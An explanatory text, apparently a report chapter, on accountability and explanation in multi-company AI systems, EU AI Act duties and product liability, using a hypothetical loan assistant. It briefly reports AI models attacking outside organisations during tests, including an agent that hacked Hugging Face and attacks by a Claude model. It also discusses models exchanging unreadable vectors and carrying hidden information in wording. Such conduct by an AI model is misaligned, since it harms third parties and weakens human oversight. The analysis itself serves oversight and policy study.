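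Lost uncertainty could do more damage in the loan assistant. Suppose one model reads an applicant's income, start date and monthly rent from scanned documents and is 90% sure of each. If its errors are independent, the chance that all three values are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. If it passes on only the values, the next model gets no sign that any of them is in doubt. C could add a confidence figure to each value, but it would need to check that the next model uses it, for example by lowering the figure and seeing whether more cases go to a person. The models that Hu and Qu tested often gave up correct answers after reading unsupported assertions, so C shouldn't assume that the next model will allow for errors in what it receives.

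A message may also carry information that a human reader would miss. Davies and Bearman describe a test for this in a single model's reasoning. Researchers reword the text without changing its apparent meaning, and if the model then does worse, the exact wording was carrying such information. Engineers could run the same test on messages between models.

### When models exchange vectors

Models could keep some of what text loses by exchanging their internal states directly. A language model reads text in small pieces called *tokens*. For each token, every layer that looks back at earlier text computes two vectors, a *key* and a *value*. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and the values to draw information from them. It stores these vectors in a *cache* to avoid computing them again. If one copy of a model passes its cache to another copy,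 the second can continue as though it had read the text itself. Two different models need a trained connector to convert one model's vectors into a form the other can use, much like the connectors between image networks and language models.

This can save time, because the sender doesn't write a message one token at a time and the receiver doesn't process it from the beginning. It can also improve accuracy by preserving detail. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each takes up 65,536 bits. Much of that space is probably redundant, and a connector may lose part of the rest, but there is room to convey, for instance, that a digit on a payslip is probably a 1 and possibly a 7.

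Davies and Bearman discuss the same temptation inside a single model. They note that reasoning in vectors rather than words could make a model significantly more efficient and capable, although nobody has confirmed that any leading commercial model works this way.

However, neither people nor a text filter like B's can read the exchange. This matters little if the cache only stores the processing of a document that C has also logged, since anyone can read the document. It matters more when the sender never puts its conclusions into words. Investigators could still save the vectors, replace them with vectors from another case and see whether the decision changes. This would show whether the vectors affected the decision, but not what they meant. Another model could translate them into words, but someone would have to test whether the translation was faithful.

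### Used, but incomplete

A component *causally uses* a message it receives if changing only the message would change what the component does. A message is a *complete account* of why it was sent if it mentions every factor that, if different, would have changed the message. A message can easily have one property without the other, because causal use depends on what happens after the message is sent and completeness depends on what happened before.

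In the earlier example, A's model rates applicants' explanations of employment gaps and marks down writers who seem not to be native speakers. Suppose it sends the message "Rating: 2 out of 5. The dates are vague." The next component refuses the loan but approves it when C's engineers change the 2 to a 4, so it used the message. But A's model would have given the same explanation a 4 if the English had been fluent. The message doesn't mention that, though everything it does say may be true, including that the dates are vague.

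The experiments above change different things, so they answer different questions.

| What investigators change | What they can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A hint in the sender's input | Whether the sender mentions a factor that influenced it | The effect of factors nobody tested |
| A fact in the retrieved passages | Whether the answer follows the passages or memory when they conflict | Which source the model used when they agreed |
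| The content of a message | Whether the next component used it | Why the sender wrote it |
| The wording of a message | Whether the next component relied on more than the apparent meaning | What the wording conveyed |

Researchers have also cut a single model's reasoning short or added mistakes to it. Young cites Lanham and colleagues, who did this with Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task. C would therefore have to test its own product on loan applications rather than rely on results from mathematics or trivia questions.

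Such tests can prove that an account is incomplete, but an account that passes them all may still omit a factor nobody thought to test. C's engineers might spend months varying income, age and job history and never think of the applicant's fluency in English.

### Explanations that don't rely on a model's word

*Provenance* is a record of the data, versions and operations that produced an output. Ordinary code can write this record while the system runs, so nobody has to ask a model how it reached its answer. A basic trace covers the messages in one run, but provenance also covers where each item came from. For the refused loan, a good record would link the letter to the prompt, the prompt to a passage, the passage to the March build of the index, and that build to a policy file that D withdrew in January.

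C could strengthen the record by adding a *hash*, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents and that changes if the contents change. If the file in the index and the withdrawn policy in D's store had the same hash, they would almost certainly be identical. C could also trace the record from the withdrawn policy to every letter whose prompt included it. That would give D a list of applicants whose cases need another look, which an explanation of a single refusal could not provide.

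However, provenance shows what went into an output rather than what affected it. If the prompt contained five passages, the record connects the letter to all five. To find out whether the two-year rule decided the case, C would still have to replay the run with the one-year rule instead. The record also depends on the people who write the code and keep the logs, and C has to rely on A's label for the model's version.

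Provenance records are often too detailed for the people who need them. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype chatbot that puts the records into a language model's prompt and lets users ask questions about them. The evaluation used six kinds of simulated user, and another model scored the conversations. Average scores for correctness and fidelity ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 out of 5, but the test included no human users, so the scores are weak evidence that the chatbot improves people's understanding.

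The chatbot also brings back the original difficulty, because it mixes the records with the language model's background knowledge, and a user may not be able to tell which is which. C could reduce this risk by having ordinary code print the important facts straight from the record, such as the policy's title, its date and whether it is still in force. Those facts could then appear beside the chatbot's answers to follow-up questions.

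## Why is it hard to hold anyone to account along the supply chain?

A provenance record could show that company C's March rebuild led to the refused loan, but someone would still have to answer for it. Accountability is an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to someone who can impose consequences. The political scientist Mark Bovens calls the one who can impose them the *forum*, which might be a regulator, a parliamentary committee or the people harmed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses this definition and adds that an accountability arrangement must settle who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. When several companies have built a product together, it can be hard to settle even who is accountable.

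### Four barriers

In 1996, Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. She later worked with Cooper and colleagues to revise them for machine learning.

The main barrier is the *problem of many hands*. So many people contribute to a system that when it does harm, nobody can easily say who is to blame. Nissenbaum found the problem at several levels. No one person in a company makes all the decisions, different groups write different modules, software depends on other software, and a fault may lie in the hardware. Pretrained models add another layer, because many people build the model and many others then build it into a product.

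Cooper and colleagues see tracing such harms as a technical problem that engineers can address. Research on failure attribution gives this view some support, but tracing only identifies the event that went wrong. People can agree that the March build dropped a field and still disagree about whose job it was to notice.

Nissenbaum's second barrier is the habit of treating "bugs" as a natural hazard. Machine learning makes this excuse more plausible, because every statistical model makes some mistakes. If a tumour detector is 94% accurate, its developers can attribute each missed tumour to the expected 6% error rate. But people decided that this rate was acceptable, and someone can ask them why. C could likewise truthfully say that searches sometimes return the wrong passage. An outsider would need C's build records to know that this mistake was avoidable.

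Another barrier is using the computer as a scapegoat, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Companies can also blame the user, as Cooper and colleagues say happened after accidents with Tesla's Autopilot. Singhal (2026) argues in *The Conscience Fallacy* that saying a model "went rogue" is a new form of scapegoating, because people supplied the model's data, ranked its outputs and wrote its guiding principles. Models can still have faults, and the attacks by Claude Mythos 5 came partly from the model's dispositions. But Anthropic trained the model and can retrain it, so a fault inside a model can usually be traced to a company that can be asked about it.

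The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. Software companies claim strong property rights over their products but disclaim responsibility for what the products do. Cooper and colleagues note that suppliers also cite trade secrets when they refuse independent audits of their systems.

### How far can each company see?

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a company can't see along the chain. A company generally knows who it deals with directly, and perhaps who those companies deal with, but often nothing further. Even when it knows who the others are, it may not know what they do. The chain can also change from one run to the next. In a tool loop, the model chooses which services to call, so the full list of companies involved may be known only after the run.

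Prompts are a simple example. Several companies can each add standing instructions to the same model, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each sees only its own. If A's instructions told the model to be cautious about financial commitments, C might see unusually strict letters and look for the reason in its own prompt.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why knowledge of a risk may not reach the company that uses a system. Suppliers may keep it confidential for commercial reasons, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several suppliers' technologies work together. A duty to disclose helps only in the first case, because in the other two suppliers have nothing to disclose until somebody tests the assembled product.

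Cobbe and colleagues conclude that the horizon makes effective risk management difficult or even impossible, because managing risk requires knowing both how a model was made and how people use it. That conclusion is too strong for the fault in the loan assistant, which C could have found without knowing anything about A's training. It is more convincing for the bias against non-native speakers, which no single bank could detect from its own records. Their paper analyses how such chains work but does not measure what companies know. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence on relationships between these organisations as relatively underdeveloped, so it is hard to say how much a typical company knows about the rest of its supply chain.

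### "I didn't make the gun"

Companies may also see little because their engineers don't think they need to look. *Modularity* means dividing software into parts that people can use without knowing how those parts work. It makes large systems manageable, but *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) found that it also shapes what engineers feel responsible for.

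They interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men. Most readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they nearly always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

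Participants' views of who was responsible depended on their position in the supply chain. One who made general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who builds machines for making pipe. He didn't know how he could prevent the harm if a customer turned the pipe into gun barrels, "because I didn't make the gun". An engineer who assembled a translation demo from existing parts didn't take full responsibility for the framework he had used, and thought the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible. A technical lead closer to the customer, who built virtual-reality software for the defence industry, was glad that programme managers dealt with clients, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

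Growth made this worse. One participant knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them once he had 10,000. Teams commonly left ethics paperwork to contractors. One user-experience researcher said software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, though he saw some value in having someone like him, who talked to customers, do it instead.

However, some of the same engineers could make a harmful use harder or decline to help with it, although none had complete control. One team removed features that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system that identifies people. Another gave low priority to a project that would have tracked garment workers' movements, until the client withdrew. One company cancelled a contract after news reports about how the customer was using its software.

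The sample is small and not random, and the interviews predate most of today's products, so we can't infer from them how common these attitudes are. They do show how people can disclaim responsibility without lying. In the loan assistant example, every company could say something true to shift responsibility to somebody else.

| Company | Deals directly with | May not know | What it could truthfully say |
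|---|---|---|---|
| A (language model) | C | That D uses the product to decide on loans | The model applied the rule in its prompt |
| B (content filter) | C | Which policy the letter relied on | The letter contained no abusive language |
| Credit bureau | C | What else affected the decision | The score was correct |
| C (integrator) | A, B, the bureau and D | How A trained the model | The two-year rule came from one of D's documents |
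| D (bank) | C and the applicant | That C rebuilt the index in March | The bank's current policy allows the loan |

C has the weakest excuse, because D had marked the document as withdrawn and C's rebuild dropped the mark. But D may not know that, and the applicant certainly doesn't. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls such a situation a "nobody's fault" environment. It attributes this to the lack of common standards and good records, and to the number of companies involved.

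### Contracts that move the blame

Companies can agree in advance who will bear a loss. Cobbe and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI providers typically offer smaller customers a standard take-it-or-leave-it contract. In such contracts, providers reserve the right to change or withdraw the service and disclaim responsibility for what happens when customers use it. A bank may be able to negotiate better terms, but whoever signs it, a disclaimer shifts the loss from a failure to another company without giving that company the knowledge to prevent the failure.

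Suppose it costs C €500 to test each rebuild of the index. Without a test, there is a 2% chance that the rebuild drops the mark on withdrawn policies, which would cause 200 wrongful refusals at a cost to D of €1,000 each. The expected loss is

0.02 × 200 × €1,000 = €4,000

The test is therefore well worth its price. But if the contract leaves the whole loss with D, C saves €500 by skipping the test. D would pay for it but doesn't know that C is rebuilding the index.

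An *indemnity*, a promise to cover another party's losses, can make this better or worse. If C promises to cover D's losses from faults in C's index, C has a reason to prevent those faults. If D indemnifies C instead, C has even less reason to test. C's promise may still be worth little to D if D has to prove that the index was at fault and only C has the records.

Usage policies can also shift responsibility without giving the parties more information. A's policy might require a person to review every loan refusal. If D sends refusals that nobody has read, A can say that D broke the rules. But A may have no way to check, and C may never have told D about the requirement. The policy would then help A avoid blame for a failure without having made the failure less likely.

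Companies can gain from this confusion, but *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* notes that they may also suffer legal and reputational damage from problems that began elsewhere in the chain. D therefore has good reason to demand notice of every rebuild, along with the test results. Widder and Nafus suggest that customers could routinely ask suppliers for this sort of information, as they already do in supply chains for physical goods.

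### The strike on Minab

In a far graver case, a US missile strike killed about 120 children at an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, an intelligence and military command platform that runs on software from Palantir.

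Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude. Early public evidence of Claude's use in the war was limited. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), published in March, cited two unnamed sources and said the Pentagon hadn't clarified how it was using the model.

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Iran school strike, because the company didn't have access. *Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports his comments and describes a wider lack of knowledge among AI executives who sell to the military. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei also said that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision.

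These two statements are compatible, but the second offers little reassurance. If a policy only requires a human to make the final decision, a customer can comply with it whatever the model's output was. Amnesty International USA criticised Amodei for being quick to shift the blame to an unnamed "human". He may only have been describing the policy, but without access he couldn't know whether the people involved had made a mistake or relied on a bad recommendation.

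The case shows that a supplier may not know, even months later, whether its component contributed to a disaster. Military secrecy can apparently keep this information even from a company with a direct contract, so distance along the chain doesn't fully explain the problem. Anthropic's model ran inside Palantir's platform, but Anthropic had also won a $200 million contract from the Pentagon.

The case can't show what caused the strike. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review, which reportedly found that outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system all contributed. The headline overstates this finding, since the system is only one of three reported factors. Former officials told O'Connor that the military's AI systems largely worked as programmed and that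 people may have been unable to keep up, but they were speaking about the war in general rather than this strike.

Claude's use in the campaign also doesn't show that it was involved in this strike. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government has said it used Grok, a model from one of Elon Musk's companies, to enable strikes on Iran. The pace of the campaign doesn't show that Claude was involved either. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at the same time, and planners may have chosen some of them long before.

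To establish the cause, investigators would need the history of this target, including how old the intelligence was, what any software displayed, and who approved the strike. The Pentagon is the organisation most likely to have those records. In July, lawmakers demanded that it release the findings of its probe (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). It had not done so by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

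### Can the deployer always be made to answer?

One objection is that this exaggerates the difficulty. The deployer chose the system and what to use it for, so it can answer for the result however many suppliers it has. D chose to automate its lending and to send letters nobody had read. The applicant knows D's name, and D can reverse the refusal today. If D thinks C is at fault, it can pursue C at its own expense.

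This is a strong argument about who should answer first, because an applicant shouldn't have to investigate a supply chain before she can complain. The accountability horizon is also a poor excuse for D here, because the fault lay only one step away, at a company D had hired and could have questioned.

But a deployer may be able to compensate someone without being able to explain or correct what happened. Cooper and colleagues distinguish liability, which concerns compensating victims, from accountability, which requires whoever is to blame to come forward and answer for the harm. If A's model is biased against non-native speakers, twenty banks could be made to pay without any of them learning why it happened, and only A could correct the model. Cooper and colleagues favour *strict liability*, meaning liability without proof of fault, for whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. C was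 best placed to prevent the dropped field and A to prevent the bias, so always holding the deployer liable would often mean holding the wrong company liable.

Layered proposals instead make each company responsible for its own part. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (2023) starts from the view that developers and deployers have distinct responsibilities. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the user of a system responsible but also hold suppliers to account according to what they contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. In the loan assistant, D would answer to the applicant for the decision, C to D for the index, and A to its customers and regulators for the model.

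A layered scheme risks letting each company blame another. It works only if the suppliers' duties are added to D's rather than replacing them, so that D can't send the applicant away to argue with C. Companies that share responsibility also need to share information. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it passes between companies and requiring AI providers to find out who their customers are and what they intend to do. They acknowledge that customer checks would let a provider see only a step or two further along the chain. Seeing that far would have been enough to catch the dropped field, but probably not the bias.

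The Minab case is a problem for both views. The Pentagon is known to have deployed the system, and lawmakers have asked it to explain itself, but nearly nine months after the strike it had published no findings. Dividing responsibility more carefully among the suppliers wouldn't have changed that, because somebody would still need the power to make the Pentagon disclose what it knows.

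## Whom does the law hold responsible?

A regulator can fine a company for neglecting a legal duty over an AI system, and a court can order the company to compensate someone it has harmed. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies along the supply chain and backs them with fines, but it gives an injured person no right to compensation. That right has to come from product liability law, data protection law or national rules on negligence and contracts. The woman whom bank D wrongly refused a loan could therefore find that several companies had legal duties but none owed her compensation.

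### Models and systems in the AI Act

The AI Act regulates models separately from the systems that contain them. An *AI system* infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A *general-purpose AI model* can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many systems, which largely matches what engineers call a foundation model.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that supplies a general-purpose AI model to a builder in the EU is the model's provider. The builder may be the provider of the finished system. Company A therefore has a model provider's duties whatever C does with the model. It must, among other things, "make available information and documentation to providers of AI systems" who want to build on the model, and keep that material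 up to date.

The Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its provider must then assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply documentation to builders unless the model poses systemic risk.

These duties would have done little to help the loan applicant, because A's documentation describes A's model and the fault was in C's index. The documentation could help with the bias against non-native speakers, but only if A had tested for that bias.

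If A supplies its model outside the EU and clearly excludes its use in the EU, but C builds it into a product for the EU anyway, the European Commission treats C as the model's provider. C would then have to document a training process it had never seen, so it has a strong reason to check A's terms before using the model.

### When a builder becomes a provider

Most builders never retrain a model, but they can still become the provider of a system. The AI Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use, and the provider of a high-risk system has many more duties than a company that only uses one. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* gives the official text on how those duties can pass to another company. The last row below comes from the Commission's guidelines and concerns models.

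| What a company does | What it becomes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market | The system's provider, though a contract can allocate the duties differently | D launches C's standard loan assistant as its own product |
| Makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system | Provider of the modified system | D's engineers rebuild the assistant in a way C never planned for |
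| Changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk | The system's provider | D uses a general office assistant to decide on loans |
| Retrains a general-purpose model on a very large scale | Provider of the modified model | C spends more than a third of the original training computation on changing A's model |

D may be a provider even without Article 25, because the Act's definition of a provider also covers a company that has a system developed and puts it into service under its own name. D hired C to build the assistant, so D is probably its provider as well as its deployer, even though D can't see the index. If C had sold a standard product under its own name, C would be the provider.

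When a system passes to a new provider under Article 25, the old one is no longer its provider but must still help the new one. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out that this help includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving the new provider access for testing. The old provider does not have these duties if it has clearly specified that its system "is not to be changed into a high-risk AI system".

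That exception gives suppliers a reason to exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), such an exclusion wouldn't keep an assistant out of the high-risk category if the supplier presents it as suitable for almost anything or promotes lending in its sales material. The supplier would then be the provider of a high-risk system from the start. The guidelines are a draft and wouldn't bind a court even in final form.

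Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and other components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus made breaches of this duty, and of the duty to help a new provider, punishable by fines. The agreement requirement could extend the accountability horizon by a step, since C would have to agree with A and B on what each will disclose. But the companies write the agreement themselves, and a small integrator may have to accept whatever A offers.

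"Substantial modification" is harder to apply to composed systems than to most products, because composed systems change all the time. The AI Act's definition covers a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or its purpose. If C had said in its assessment that it would replace A's model every few months, and had explained how it would test each replacement, an ordinary replacement might not count as a substantial modification. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank CERRE, notes that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibility along the supply chain.

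#### Should a harmless component count as high-risk?

The AI Act exempts some systems on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. A document search tool might qualify. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft, linked AI systems are assessed together when their coordinated actions serve a high-risk purpose. BSA, a software industry group, objects to a related paragraph under which a system that would be exempt on its own can lose its exemption as part of a larger one. BSA argues that this abandons the Act's focus on risk.

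The loan assistant example supports the Commission's position. Finding a passage in a manual is a very narrow, procedural task, yet it decided the applicant's case. BSA's concern is reasonable for a component such as a spelling checker, which can't change who gets a loan. A sensible final version would keep the exemption for components that don't influence the decision.

#### A third of the training computation

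The Commission's test for retrained models is more generous to builders. A company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is significant, and the Commission's guide to significance is

computation used for the modification > ⅓ × computation used for the original model

Suppose A's model has 100 billion parameters and took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. C fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of loan correspondence. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁵, nearly three million times more. Prompts and retrieval involve no training, so C could use them to build a thousand products on A's model without becoming the model's provider.

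The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the computation threshold. It chose computation as the measure because heavy retraining probably changes a model a great deal, but even a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. The threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat such a change as significant, though the guidelines would give a builder little warning.

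### Which duties apply now?

The AI Act has come into effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the stage that matters most to the loan applicant.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including credit assessment |
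| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 25 is in the postponed part of the Act, so the duty to make a written agreement about a high-risk system begins only in December 2027 for a product like the loan assistant. But A must already give C documentation about its model.

Since August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It also supervises many systems in which the same company or group provides both the model and the product built on it. In the loan assistant, these come from different companies, so the AI Office would supervise A and national authorities would supervise C and D. For a bank's lending system, the national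 authority is usually the financial supervisor. An investigator looking into the bias would need both the AI Office and the national authorities.

### Does the AI Act cover tests that go wrong?

The Commission's first major use of these powers concerns models that broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concern an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, and Anthropic's incidents with three organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.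 According to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026), the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and formal investigations could open that month.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies at all. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development of a model or system before it goes on the market. On one reading, the Act therefore doesn't cover a company that tests an unreleased model, even if the model attacks someone.

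The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition well. The models attacked a real company's database, but they were supposed to be in a simulation.

The Commission's argument is stronger for models that were already on the market. The exclusion covers activity before a model reaches the market, and the 2025 guidelines treat everything from the main training run onwards as a single life cycle, throughout which the provider must manage systemic risk. A later test of a released model would therefore fall within that duty. The companies' argument is stronger for a research model that nobody outside the company has used. Even then, the guidelines count a model as on the market if its provider uses it internally in ways that are essential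 to a service for others or affect people's rights in the EU.

Under a broad exemption, the law would not cover tests in which developers deliberately switch off safeguards, but a narrow one could discourage companies from running those tests, which they need to discover dangerous behaviour. Businesses and researchers have asked for clearer guidance on the exemptions, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Commission text. The scope of the exemption will remain uncertain until the Court of Justice rules.

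### Software as a defective product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, sets out the EU's new rules on compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

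The directive's definition of a product "includes electricity, digital manufacturing files, raw materials and software". A component can be intangible, or a connected digital service that the product needs in order to work. A model that A hosts on its own computers could therefore count as a component of C's product.

The loan assistant injures nobody, so it illustrates these rules poorly. Suppose C also sells an assistant that tells patients at home how much of a medicine to take. After a careless rebuild, the assistant's index returns a withdrawn dosage. A's model repeats the dosage, and B's checker, which B sells to catch such errors, approves the answer. A patient takes too much and suffers €60,000 of damage.

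C is liable as the manufacturer, including for defective components it integrated. It can't argue that the product was sound when the patient bought it and became defective only with the rebuild, because the directive rules out that defence for software, including updates, within the manufacturer's control. B may be liable too, because a court deciding whether a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" is defective must consider whether it failed to prevent damage. A has a better defence, since its model accurately repeated the text it received. A component maker also escapes liability if it proves the defect came from the design of the larger product.

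However, a court also has to consider "the reasonably foreseeable effect on the product of other products" used with it, so A can't defend itself only by showing that its model works well alone. If models like A's were known to repeat dangerous dosages from bad documents, the patient could argue that A should have expected this. The directive therefore allows for components that are safe alone but unsafe in combination, and leaves judges to decide how much each maker should have foreseen.

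If C and B are both liable, they are *jointly and severally* liable, which means the patient can claim the full €60,000 from either. The company that pays can then try to recover a share from the other under national law. Researchers who trace failures disagree about whether to blame the component that made the error or the checker that missed it, but the patient can leave C and B to resolve that between themselves. Neither company can use a contract to limit what it owes her, although C can agree not to seek reimbursement from a very small software supplier.

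A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, becomes a manufacturer itself. If a clinic replaced the dosage assistant's model and created a new danger that C hadn't foreseen, the clinic would take on this liability. It could avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part it hadn't changed.

#### Getting the evidence

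The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be difficult if C held all the records. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order C to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If C doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

A court must also presume a defect or a causal link, or both, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that what she needs to prove is likely. C can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by producing a trace showing that the assistant had recommended the right dose.

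These rules give companies a reason to keep good records, because a company without a trace has little evidence to rebut a presumption. But a court can order C to disclose only what C has. If the fault lies inside A's model, the patient may have to sue A as well, and she might not know that until she has used C's records to rule out the index.

#### What countries can still decide

EU countries have to write the directive into their own law, and they may make its protection stronger or weaker only where it allows them to. For example, a manufacturer normally escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but the directive lets countries remove this defence in certain cases. That could matter for AI, since developers often discover a model's dangerous behaviour only after release.

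National law also determines whether a person can claim for losses such as pain and suffering, how companies divide the compensation among themselves, and whether a public scheme helps victims when a manufacturer is insolvent. Two patients with the same injury could therefore receive different amounts in different countries.

### Why the loan applicant gets nothing from the directive

The directive covers death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property (unless it is used only for work), and the destruction or corruption of private data. People can claim financial losses only when those losses result from one of these kinds of damage.

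Suppose the applicant wanted €10,000 over three years and D would have charged 8% interest. After the refusal she borrows elsewhere at 14%, which costs her about €1,000 more in total. Even with a perfect trace, a proven defect and an admission from C, she could recover nothing under the directive. If she had developed a medically recognised depression, she might have a claim, but she would have to show that the letter caused it.

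D can't use the directive against C either, because only natural persons can claim under it. D has to rely on its contract, which may disclaim C's responsibility for this kind of loss.

She keeps any other rights she has. The GDPR provides compensation for financial and non-financial damage, but only if someone has broken that law. D may have done so by automating the decision unlawfully or by not giving her the explanation she was entitled to. Applying the wrong lending policy to correct personal data isn't obviously a breach. In many countries, ordinary negligence law restricts claims for purely financial loss between people who have no contract, and she had none with C. Banks generally don't have to lend to everyone who meets their published criteria. Few people would go to court over €1,000 in any case.

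If the bias against non-native speakers had caused her refusal, she might do better under discrimination law, where she wouldn't have to show that a product was defective.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for cases that product liability doesn't reach. It would have helped people who sued for negligence under national law. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law.

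*Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about bringing back AI liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats, called the withdrawal of the earlier rules "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, compared AI companies to the makers of exploding phone chargers and wanted the rules to cover testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

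The comparison with phone chargers is weaker than it sounds, since the Product Liability Directive already treats software much like a charger. Kokalari's reply overlooks that any fine under the AI Act goes to the public budget, not to the applicant. The old proposal would have made it easier for her to prove C's fault, but it left the underlying claim to national law, so she could still have lost in a country that doesn't compensate purely financial harm. To help her, a new law would have to specify which financial losses can be compensated.

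### Can a company blame its AI?

Courts outside the EU have mostly rejected companies' attempts to treat their AI as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded the passenger about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

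His loss was purely financial, so he would have had no claim under the EU's Product Liability Directive. He won because the airline had been careless about giving customers accurate information. The loan applicant might try the same argument in Canada if D had told her in its letter that its policy required two years in a job, and she had borrowed elsewhere as a result. However, the tribunal didn't consider whether a supplier of the chatbot should pay part of the damages, and its decisions don't bind other courts.

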